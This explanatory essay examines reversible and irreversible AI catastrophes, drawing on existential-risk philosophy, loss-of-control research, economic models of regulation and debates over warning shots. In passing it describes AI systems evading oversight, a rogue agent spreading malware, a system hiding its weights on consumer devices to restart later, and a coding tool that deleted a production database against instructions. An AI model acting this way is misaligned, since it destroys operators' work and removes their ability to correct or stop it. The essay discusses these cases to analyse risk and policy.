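# Reversible and Irreversible AI Catastrophes: Their Effects on Companies and Regulation

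## What makes an AI catastrophe reversible or irreversible

An AI catastrophe is a very large-scale disaster that artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause. It is reversible, or recoverable, if the society it strikes can still repair the damage, learn and change course, even though the deaths are permanent. It is irreversible, or unrecoverable, if people can never regain the range of possible futures they had before it. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems is another.

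Reversible and irreversible AI catastrophes can both affect what AI companies build and what governments require of them, but at different times. After a reversible catastrophe, legislatures, regulators and companies still exist and can respond to it. An irreversible one can affect their conduct only beforehand, because someone expects it. Telling the two apart takes some care, since an event can be permanent in one respect and repairable in another.

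### Endurable and terminal disasters

The distinction is older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). He called a disaster endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, even after great destruction, and terminal if it annihilates them or cripples them permanently. Both kinds occur at every scope. Endurable disasters include the theft of one person's car and a recession that affects a whole people, while terminal ones include a fatal car crash and a genocide.

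In Bostrom's scheme, an existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He was explicit that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

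In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom listed four ways in which the loss could be permanent. Humanity could die out. It could survive but stagnate forever, for instance by never recovering from a collapse. It could reach a high level of technology but with a flaw that nobody could fix, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and divides it into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopia.

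A global catastrophe that civilisation survives meets none of these descriptions, however many people it kills. Bostrom thought that people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse, such as one caused by nuclear war, so anyone who calls a collapse permanent needs to explain why recovery would fail. This is a useful default for AI too. If a disaster leaves large numbers of people alive and free to act, the burden of proof is on whoever says they could not recover.

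Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was larger because only the second ends human history. Bostrom calculated that a population of one billion living on Earth for another billion years would amount to 10^18 years of life, or at least 10^16 lives of normal length, and extinction would prevent all of them. The calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up. Many people reject these assumptions, but they can still use the distinction between the two kinds of disaster, because whether anyone remains who could pass a law does not depend on how one values future people.

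### Harm, control and the power to change course

An AI catastrophe can be reversible or irreversible in three respects: the harm itself, such as deaths, wrecked infrastructure and lost money; the operators' control over the AI system; and society's power to change course, meaning that governments, companies and citizens can still decide to do things differently and put that decision into effect. A catastrophe is irreversible as a whole when society loses this power. Permanent harm and permanent loss of control over one system also matter a lot, but a society can suffer either and still be able to write new rules.

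AI risk researchers have paid most attention to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines this as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, and include the models behind chatbots and the software agents built on them. To cause a loss of control, a system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems evade or resist oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight is no longer meaningful.

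Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 experimental studies of traits such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating reflects the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which the paper places a generation behind the most capable ones.

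The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this phrase left unclear whether the definition included cases where recovery was possible but ruinously difficult. The 2026 definition includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as those where it is "impossible", so it covers both recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a still broader definition, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under that definition, Stix and colleagues argue, loss of control has arguably happened already. One of their examples is an AI coding tool that wiped a company's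 production database against explicit instructions. Readers can therefore infer very little from a report that somebody has "lost control" of an AI system about whether anyone can repair the damage.

Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a taxonomy on the two halves of the 2026 definition. People need plans to stop the system, remove it and rebuild if regaining control is extremely costly, but such plans are useless if regaining control is impossible. The outcome then lasts indefinitely, a state called lock-in, which nobody has the power to change. Gruetzemacher notes that such outcomes need not involve extinction and could vary considerably in severity. He divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental ones, in which people lose control through over-dependence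 or because many systems interact too fast for anyone to follow. The taxonomy also matches containment measures to each type.

His most consequential claim is that preparation can move a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Suppose the hardware in every autonomous robot stops it from working unless human-controlled infrastructure renews its cryptographic authorisation, and people can physically shut down any large power station, whatever happens to its software. People could then stop an AI system that needs robots and electricity, even if it were far cleverer than they are, because cleverness does not get it past a physical constraint.

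This argument comes from security engineering, and nobody has tested it against a superintelligent attacker. Gruetzemacher's examples depend on systems that are secure today staying secure against such an attacker. They do little about an AI system that persuades people to help it, and for that problem he relies on regulation of dangerous technologies. He also grants that many of the measures may have limited effect unless countries adopt them globally. Even if these measures fail, it still seems right that people's ability to recover from a disaster depends partly on what they built before it, so whether a type of disaster is reversible can change.

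### Five cases

The table sorts five cases by the three things that people may or may not be able to recover.

| Case | The harm | Control over the AI system | Society's power to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained cyber breach | Mostly repairable | Operators regain it | Intact |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Deaths are permanent; economies and populations can recover | Usually never in doubt | Intact, unless civilisation collapses |
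| Public release of dangerous model weights | None at first; depends on later use | Gone for good | Intact |
| Takeover by an AI system | Permanent | Gone for good | Gone for good |
| Gradual disempowerment | Diffuse, possibly permanent | Fades over years | Fades, possibly for good |

To illustrate a contained breach, Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue agent in a datacentre that writes malware and spreads it across global networks through software flaws unknown to the defenders. Staff notice, terminate the agent, and either stop evaluating that model or move the evaluations somewhere more secure. The damage may be large, but the system is off and the people in charge have a good idea of what to do differently. Most such breaches would fall well short of a catastrophe, and they are at the reversible end of the range.

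In an AI-assisted pandemic, somebody uses an AI system to help create or spread a pathogen. The deaths are permanent, but societies have survived pandemics before, and Bostrom observes that the Spanish flu scarcely shows on a graph of world population. People may never lose control of the AI system, because it does what a person asks, and if it runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it quickly. However, Bostrom's 2002 paper lists an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality among the possible routes to extinction. An AI-assisted pandemic could therefore be reversible or irreversible, depending on the pathogen and on how well prepared the world was.

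A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control of the model, even if no one has yet been harmed. Weights are the numerical parameters that make a model work, and anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Websites can delete their copies after a release, which deters casual users, but as the 2026 safety report explains, determined people will have copies elsewhere, and nobody can recall them all. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect. Governments remain free to regulate the next release.

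A successful takeover, in which AI systems gain so much power that humans can never regain control, is unrecoverable in every column. A failed attempt is closer to the contained breach, however violent it is. Whether an attempt succeeds may depend on timing. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped its operators but still runs on computers and networks that people can identify. Stopping it during that window is costly but possible. Once it has spread and set up redundant copies, stopping it may be impossible, and there may be no visible sign that this has happened.

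Gradual disempowerment, a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025, would unfold without a single catastrophic event. Gruetzemacher summarises it as a long over-dependence on AI in which people lose survival skills, lose control over infrastructure, or become unable to decide collectively to switch the systems off. No system attacks anyone, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. The idea resembles what Bostrom called "whimpers" in 2002, in which a civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably away from everything of value. Much of the work on loss of control leaves out gradual disempowerment. The 2026 safety report concentrates on active loss of control, and Stix and colleagues set disempowerment aside because it is so uncertain.

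Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, and therefore as something people can recover from. This is hard to reconcile with his own description. A society that can no longer decide to switch off its AI systems has lost the power to change course, so its recovery should count as impossible. It makes more sense to say that gradual disempowerment starts out recoverable and may become irreversible at some point that nobody could date.

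### Two scales and an uncertain boundary

How bad a disaster is and whether people can recover from it are separate questions. Survivors might rebuild after Parfit's hypothetical war that kills 99% of people, while a stable worldwide dystopia might never end even if it killed hardly anyone.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grade scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds. They compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again, so a scenario can score low on persistence and still leave permanent damage. The two axes yield three grades. "Deviation" is minor and easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can contain it with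 difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be. None of these grades fits an event that is mild but permanent, such as a release of dangerous model weights on the day it happens.

Their data cannot show how far severity and persistence diverge in practice. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to yield an estimate of economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction and two were engineered pandemics. Persistence was so hard to measure that they used the same cost estimate for both axes of their graph, as they say in a footnote. Severity and persistence therefore rise together on the graph by construction, which is no evidence that they do so in the world.

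People also cannot always tell whether they face an irreversible catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide with the knowledge they have. With AI, people could also make the opposite mistake and believe long after the event that they had recovered when they had not. Gruetzemacher sketches a system that splits its weights into pieces, hides them on consumer devices, and leaves behind a program that monitors the news and restarts the system once people relax. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect, or to attribute to a cause, once a system is in use.

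Part of the uncertainty lies in the concept of existential catastrophe itself. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds that its meaning is not completely clear and discusses, among other choices, whether to define it ex post or ex ante. Roughly, an ex post definition looks at how the future actually turned out, and an ex ante definition looks at how the event changed humanity's prospects at the time. If humanity had a one-in-ten chance of recovering from a collapse and then did recover, the collapse could well count as an existential catastrophe under an ex ante definition, but not under an ex post one. A historian could use either definition, but a regulator or a company's board has to act before the outcome is known, so it can use only an ex ante one.

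### Warnings and aftermaths

If some AI disasters are recoverable, people may learn from them in time to prevent worse ones. Writers use several terms for such events. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), an AI Impacts page by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, lists these terms together and notes that they are used inconsistently.

A warning shot, in the strict sense, is a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. A fire alarm, a term that AI Impacts takes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, need not hurt anyone. It creates common knowledge that "action is now due and socially acceptable", so that each person knows that the others know it too. A warning sign is broader than either and covers any event that increases concern about some category of existential risk. In the theory of protest movements, a trigger event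 is a shocking and highly publicised incident that vividly shows the public a serious social problem.

One event can be several of these or only one. AI Impacts lists the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 as a highly relevant warning sign for nuclear power, although the harm it did was too small to measure. It could not have been a warning shot in the strict sense, which requires a global catastrophe. The same is true of any near miss, an event that did little harm but might have done far more with worse luck. People who write about AI often use "warning shot" more loosely, for any harmful but recoverable event that raises concern about a later and worse one. The looser usage is more practical for AI because the strict definition would exclude nearly everything people might learn from.

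All of these terms apply only if someone is left to heed the warning. For companies and governments, the biggest difference between the two kinds of catastrophe is whether anyone can respond effectively afterwards. After a recoverable catastrophe, investigators can establish what went wrong, courts can award damages, voters can demand a law, and a company can decide to train its next model differently. They may do none of this, or do it badly, but they have the chance. Extinction would leave nobody to regulate. After a lasting dystopia or a completed disempowerment, there might still be parliaments and firms, and even new laws, but none that could restore what people had lost.

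People therefore cannot learn about unrecoverable catastrophes by trial and error. Bostrom observes that humanity's attitudes to risk developed that way, through dangers such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents, each of which left survivors who could adjust. Experiments help only to a limited extent because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous traits under realistic conditions. There are no historical examples either, because humanity has survived every past disaster. The possibility of an unrecoverable AI catastrophe can thus influence a company's plans or a country's laws only through people who think it might happen and who must persuade others without an example.

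## Economic models of when to regulate a technology whose harm may be permanent

A government that wants to prevent an unrecoverable catastrophe has to act on a forecast. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, at first for the development of natural areas and more recently for AI. Their central result is that the risk of an irreversible mistake is a reason to wait if the decision-maker can learn something by waiting. The models below describe what a government should do to make people as well off as possible. They are not evidence that governments behave this way, and most of their numbers are illustrative.

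### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a valley could hold either a wilderness or a reservoir, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in twenty years. Society can preserve the valley now and flood it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if people expect to know more later, they should count the loss of that choice against developing now. A project whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs may therefore be worth postponing, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

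The economist Claude Henry published the same result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Economists call the gain from keeping such a choice open its option value. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) helped establish the term.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical new technology that earns 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous, in which case it earns 10 in the first period, causes a loss L at the end of that period, and earns nothing more. A government can allow deployment now or wait one period while researchers find out for certain whether the technology is dangerous.

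Deploying now gives a certain benefit of 10 in the first period, followed by a 0.9 chance of another 10 and a 0.1 chance of losing L, so its expected value is 19 − 0.1L. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit. In the second period, the government allows the technology only if it is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is therefore better whenever L is greater than 100.

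| Choice | Recoverable loss (L = 40) | Permanent loss (L = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 15 | −1 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 6 | −10 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

The probability of danger is 10% in both columns, but the government should deploy at once if the loss is 40 and wait if it is 200. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 0.1L, so it is better when 0.1L is greater than 10. The probability of danger would have to exceed 25% to justify waiting with a loss of 40, but only 5% with a loss of 200.

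Permanence affects this example only through the size of L. A harm that nobody can stop keeps accumulating, so it will usually cause a larger loss than a repairable one, but deployment would still be the better choice if the permanent loss were 40. A government should worry about permanence because it makes a loss larger and because it prevents anyone from correcting the mistake.

The result also depends heavily on what people learn while they wait. A pause without useful safety research would have no option value, and the best choice at L = 200 would be never to deploy, which is worth 0. Most real research would reduce the uncertainty without eliminating it. Suppose a safety test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a dangerous technology. At L = 200, waiting for the test and then deploying whatever passes is better than never deploying only if the test catches a dangerous technology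 at least 53% of the time.

Economists first established the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing decisions and for projects whose benefits rise in proportion to their scale. The effect is less certain to hold when a government can choose any amount of development and the benefit of each additional unit varies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but it fails if people are too unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

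### Slow adoption, then fast

A real government could allow AI in some sectors and not in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, so a sector that keeps the old one forgoes more and more output over time.

The new technology may also have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at an unknown date and harms every sector then using the technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of those sectors can go back to the old technology, but the rest suffer the harm indefinitely. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots once students rely on them, even if chatbots prove to harm learning.

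Acemoglu and Lensman assume that nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but that each year without one makes it less likely. They call this "no news is good news", though writers on AI risk dispute whether a quiet period should reassure anyone. In their numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The estimated probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

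A sector should switch to the new technology when

current gain > μ × λ × η × loss.

The current gain is the extra output that the sector would produce today. On the right-hand side, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the loss is the present value of the harm and the missing output. If η were zero, people could end any disaster at once by switching back. The right-hand side would then be zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology became more productive. All of the delay in this model therefore comes from irreversibility.

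The least dangerous sectors switch to the new technology first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, a disaster would leave half of the sectors using the new technology unable to switch back, and would do harm worth one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, half should have switched by about year 35, and the rest should follow within another eight years. Adoption accelerates because expected harm is proportional to the probability of disaster, so when that probability falls from 4% to 2%, the planner can accept roughly twice as much potential harm.

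These dates are not a reliable timetable for AI. The long initial wait partly reflects an assumption that the two technologies start out equally productive, so sectors gain almost nothing by switching early. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are.

Their most surprising result is that people should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. Faster growth makes the technology more harmful if a disaster comes. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay forfeits relatively little of it. Early on, faster growth also gives sectors more reason to switch, so the effect appears only later.

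This result assumes that the harm grows with the technology's capability and is larger than the technology's output. When Acemoglu and Lensman held the harm constant in an appendix to their 2023 working paper, faster growth sped up adoption. The same happens in sectors where the harm is smaller than the output. It seems reasonable to assume that a more capable AI system could do more damage, but much less obvious that the damage would exceed the benefits in every sector. If the size of the harm is unknown, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even when the expected harm is small.

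The model does not include extinction or a loss of society's ability to change course. A government survives the disaster and moves every sector it can back to the old technology, so the permanent harm is confined to sectors that cannot switch back. The new technology also improves at a fixed rate, regardless of what anyone does. The model is therefore informative about how quickly to let businesses use AI, but much less informative about how quickly a frontier developer should train its next system.

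### Why companies move too fast, and what might slow them

Companies in the model follow the same rule as the planner but count only the harm they would bear themselves, so they switch too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with companies whose private harm is the square root of the social harm, so a company bears 2 of a total harm of 4. With the slower growth rate, their formula gives full adoption after about 30 years.

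Industries can also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The platforms would then be among the first to adopt AI when they should be among the last.

A tax on use could correct both problems if the government set a different rate for each sector. The right tax equals the expected harm that a company ignores, so it is higher where the company bears less of the harm and where it is less likely to be able to switch back. The tax should eventually fall to zero if people learn about the risk faster than the technology grows. If the technology grows faster, the tax remains, because the potential harm increases faster than people's confidence that the technology is safe.

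Setting a separate tax for each sector would require a lot of information. A single tax for all sectors would be easier to set. It can delay adoption everywhere, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. It therefore works fully only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the ones where companies would suffer most.

Acemoglu and Lensman also consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-harm sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that if companies ignore part of the harm in every sector, some version of this policy is better than no regulation. They also prove that combining it with a tax is better still. They compare it to the European Union's AI Act, which treats uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk.

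These remedies all apply before the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes imposed afterward on the harm done, partly because such taxes would not affect companies' choice of technology at that point. Companies that can switch back would do so anyway, and the rest cannot. In other work, Gans finds that liability and other after-the-fact rules outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios.

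### Learning about harm through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, but they say early use might speed up learning or add to the risk. The economist Joshua Gans focuses on this assumption in his reply, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls it "lab learning" because it implies that researchers can discover the harm without putting the product on the market.

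Learning about harms in the lab is realistic for medicines and building materials, which regulators routinely test before sale. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour for the worse once millions of people use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, also lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

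Gans's model has two periods, and a government chooses how much of the economy uses AI in each. In his main version, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and there is a 26% probability of a harm of 4, the expected harm is 1.04. This is slightly more than the benefit, so a government that could learn nothing would never allow AI.

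If the government can learn through use and can withdraw AI afterwards, it should allow AI everywhere at once. It expects to lose 0.04 in the first period but finds out whether AI is safe. There is a 74% chance that AI is safe and earns 1 in the second period, so the plan is worth 0.70. If the government cannot withdraw AI, it should start with a little under half of the economy, which limits the permanent damage and still gives it a fair chance of discovering the harm.

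The table shows how learning changes the best amount of adoption in the first period, compared with no learning. An optimist here is someone who thinks the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and a pessimist thinks the opposite.

| How people discover the harm | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More adoption | Less for an optimist; more for some pessimists |
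| In the lab | No change | Less for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

In both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, an optimist who cannot withdraw the technology should slow down. The models differ most over recoverable harm, where Gans finds a reason to hurry, because if a government can reverse a decision, trying it out is often the easiest way to discover whether it was a mistake. Gans (2025), the published version of the paper, keeps the conclusion that reversibility strengthens the case for faster adoption.

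His argument also holds only if harm rises in proportion to use. Suppose, in the earlier example with a permanent loss of 200, that the government would learn nothing by waiting but would learn the truth from a pilot at a tenth of full scale. If the loss also shrinks to a tenth, the pilot earns 1, has an expected loss of 2, and allows a second period worth 9, for a total of 8, which is much better than never deploying. But if a pilot could cause the full loss of 200, as one escaped pathogen or one AI system that got out of control might, its value drops to 1 − 20 + 9 = −10, and the government should not run it.

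Gans wrote mainly about harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and observed that fears of catastrophe mostly concern future systems. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, he recommended more small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. This is good advice for most commercial uses of AI. It would be much harder to follow for a system that could do unlimited damage on its first trial, and a government would then have to rely on laboratory tests, however imperfect.

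Gans adds that learning about a harm is useful only if people have an alternative to switch to. By the time a harm is discovered, developers may have developed one AI architecture so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. He therefore suggests public funding for architectures that the market neglects. Such funding would affect the direction of development, while nearly everything else in these models concerns its pace.

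### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for greater wealth. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. In his model, society chooses once how many years to use AI and cannot learn about the risk along the way, so waiting has no option value.

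People should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Economists value a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio is 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

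When people should stop using the technology depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should stop after 40 years, with consumption 55 times higher and a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

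At an annual risk of 2%, the ratio falls to 5, below today's value of 6. In that case, people should not use the technology at all under any of the utility functions Jones tried. He says he made up the risk figures, and nobody can currently tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what the decision depends on than for deciding whether to use the technology.

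Jones found that higher risk aversion calls for more caution, with one major exception. If AI also led to medical advances that extended life, people could reasonably accept much larger risks of extinction. Additional wealth matters less and less as people get richer, but years of life saved are directly comparable to years put at risk.

Governments can also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and calculates how much they should spend. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head.

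His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which could in principle be avoided. Spending a full year's national output would eliminate half of this avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, a country should spend 15.8% of its output each year of the decade on reducing the risk. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% was justified, counting only people who are already alive. Spending nothing is best if the risk is low and spending would reduce it very little.

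The calculation's weak point is that Jones had to assume how much the spending would reduce the risk, because nobody has measured it. If spending cannot reduce the risk, it is not justified, however highly lives are valued. However, the calculation does not depend on concern for distant generations or on a disaster having already happened. A legislature that thought the risk was about 1% could justify a large safety budget with the value-of-life figures it already uses for road safety.

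### When caution is also irreversible

Waiting also causes permanent losses. In the two-period example, the government never recovers the 10 it gives up in the first period by waiting. Suppose the technology would also have cured a disease in that period, raising the first-period benefit to 25. With a loss of 200, deploying now is then worth 14 and waiting is worth 9. Patients who die during the wait are as irreplaceable as the victims of a disaster, so the irreversibility effect favours whichever choice leaves more room to correct a serious mistake, which is not always the cautious one.

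Companies face irreversible decisions too. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observes that most investments are sunk costs, which firms cannot recover if they change their minds. Firms can often wait for more information before they commit, so uncertainty makes them hold back. He concludes that governments that want investment need to offer stability and credibility.

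An AI company may postpone a datacentre if it cannot tell what the rules will be, and a rule announced before construction costs it less than the same rule imposed unexpectedly afterwards. The mere prospect of regulation can also discourage innovation. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

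Regulation may also be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that governments relax restrictions as the danger recedes, and they recommend updating policies as people learn more. A real government might keep a ban long after it was needed. In the two-period example, a one-in-five chance of this would reduce the value of waiting from 9 to 7.2. At a loss of 110, where deploying is worth 8, deploying would then be the better choice. At a loss of 200, a ban would still be slightly better even if the government were certain never to lift it, because never deploying is worth 0 and deploying is worth −1.

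## The dispute over whether a recoverable AI disaster would serve as a warning

In the economic models, learning from a disaster is automatic. Real people would first have to agree on what had happened and what to do about it, and writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether they would. Much of this argument has taken place on internet forums and rests on analogies and imagined scenarios, so it is more useful for identifying what a good response would depend on than for predicting whether one would occur.

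### The case that a disaster would curb research

COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments then did little to prevent the next pandemic. Some people concluded that an AI disaster would change just as little. The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) rejected the comparison in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

lc thought Three Mile Island was a better precedent. Opponents of nuclear power had warned for years that a meltdown could happen, experts had told them it was impossible, and then one happened. The accident did little harm, but by lc's account the regulation that followed made new American plants uneconomic. The difference was that people had someone to blame. A natural disease leaves the public with only some dull institutional failures to complain about, whereas an industrial accident has an industry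 behind it. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research. The reaction would look more like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 than the response to COVID, and it would include plenty of counterproductive measures.

In the comments, lc sketched how this might happen. A large company sells an AI agent that is mediocre at war games and incapable of original research. Customers install it in infrastructure and military equipment, and a group of these agents openly turns on people and kills many of them. Everyone knows who sold it, so politicians compete to condemn the company, the company closes its AI research, and Congress creates a regulator like the one for medicines. lc answered the objection that research would move abroad by arguing that researchers who left would lose their funding, and that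 American rules on medicines slow medical progress worldwide even though they apply only in the United States.

lc did not expect a recoverable AI disaster, because an AI system able to cause one would probably also be able to kill everyone. The commenter Bucky agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation but worried about small ones, which weaker systems are more likely to cause. Bucky also pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns at home whatever other countries do, and that voters notice money spent on preparing for pandemics more than growth lost to nuclear regulation. lc accepted this as a better explanation than the one in the post. As with nuclear power, there are companies to blame for an AI disaster, but one country's precautions may not be enough, as with a pandemic.

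A warning also has to come in time. Early writers on AI risk, particularly Yudkowsky and Bostrom, often assumed that AI systems would go from seeming safe to being unstoppable with little in between. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to doubt this. Developers keep retraining and replacing their models, so a model that expected to be replaced might make a clumsy attempt to gain power before it could succeed. Capabilities are uneven, so a system might be excellent at hacking but have poor judgment about everything else it needed to gain power. Progress might also stall, leaving more time for partial failures.

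The post does not call such warnings likely, but it argues that they would matter politically because governments find it easier to respond to a failure that has occurred than to act on a forecast. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

### How the response could go wrong

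Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also discuss COVID but focus on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or contagious in the laboratory. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers perform and have brought little benefit. As of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, and the issue had become more politicised.

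This case is awkward for lc's theory because there may have been a culprit. lc's explanation was that the public never came to blame American laboratories. But that makes the theory depend on people finding the culprit quickly, and another commenter, Donald Hobson, described how they might fail to. In his scenario, a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts think an AI system hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists, poor security or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that AI was responsible, but some experts still disagree, the disaster is no longer news, and nobody knows which AI system did it.

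An AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to trace, because the pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. A developer might find the relevant conversations in its records, but only if it had kept them and the culprit had not spread the work over several accounts and models. A severe pandemic could also take up governments' money and attention for years while AI developers carried on almost as normal. Society would recover, but it might have lost the time it needed to prevent a worse disaster.

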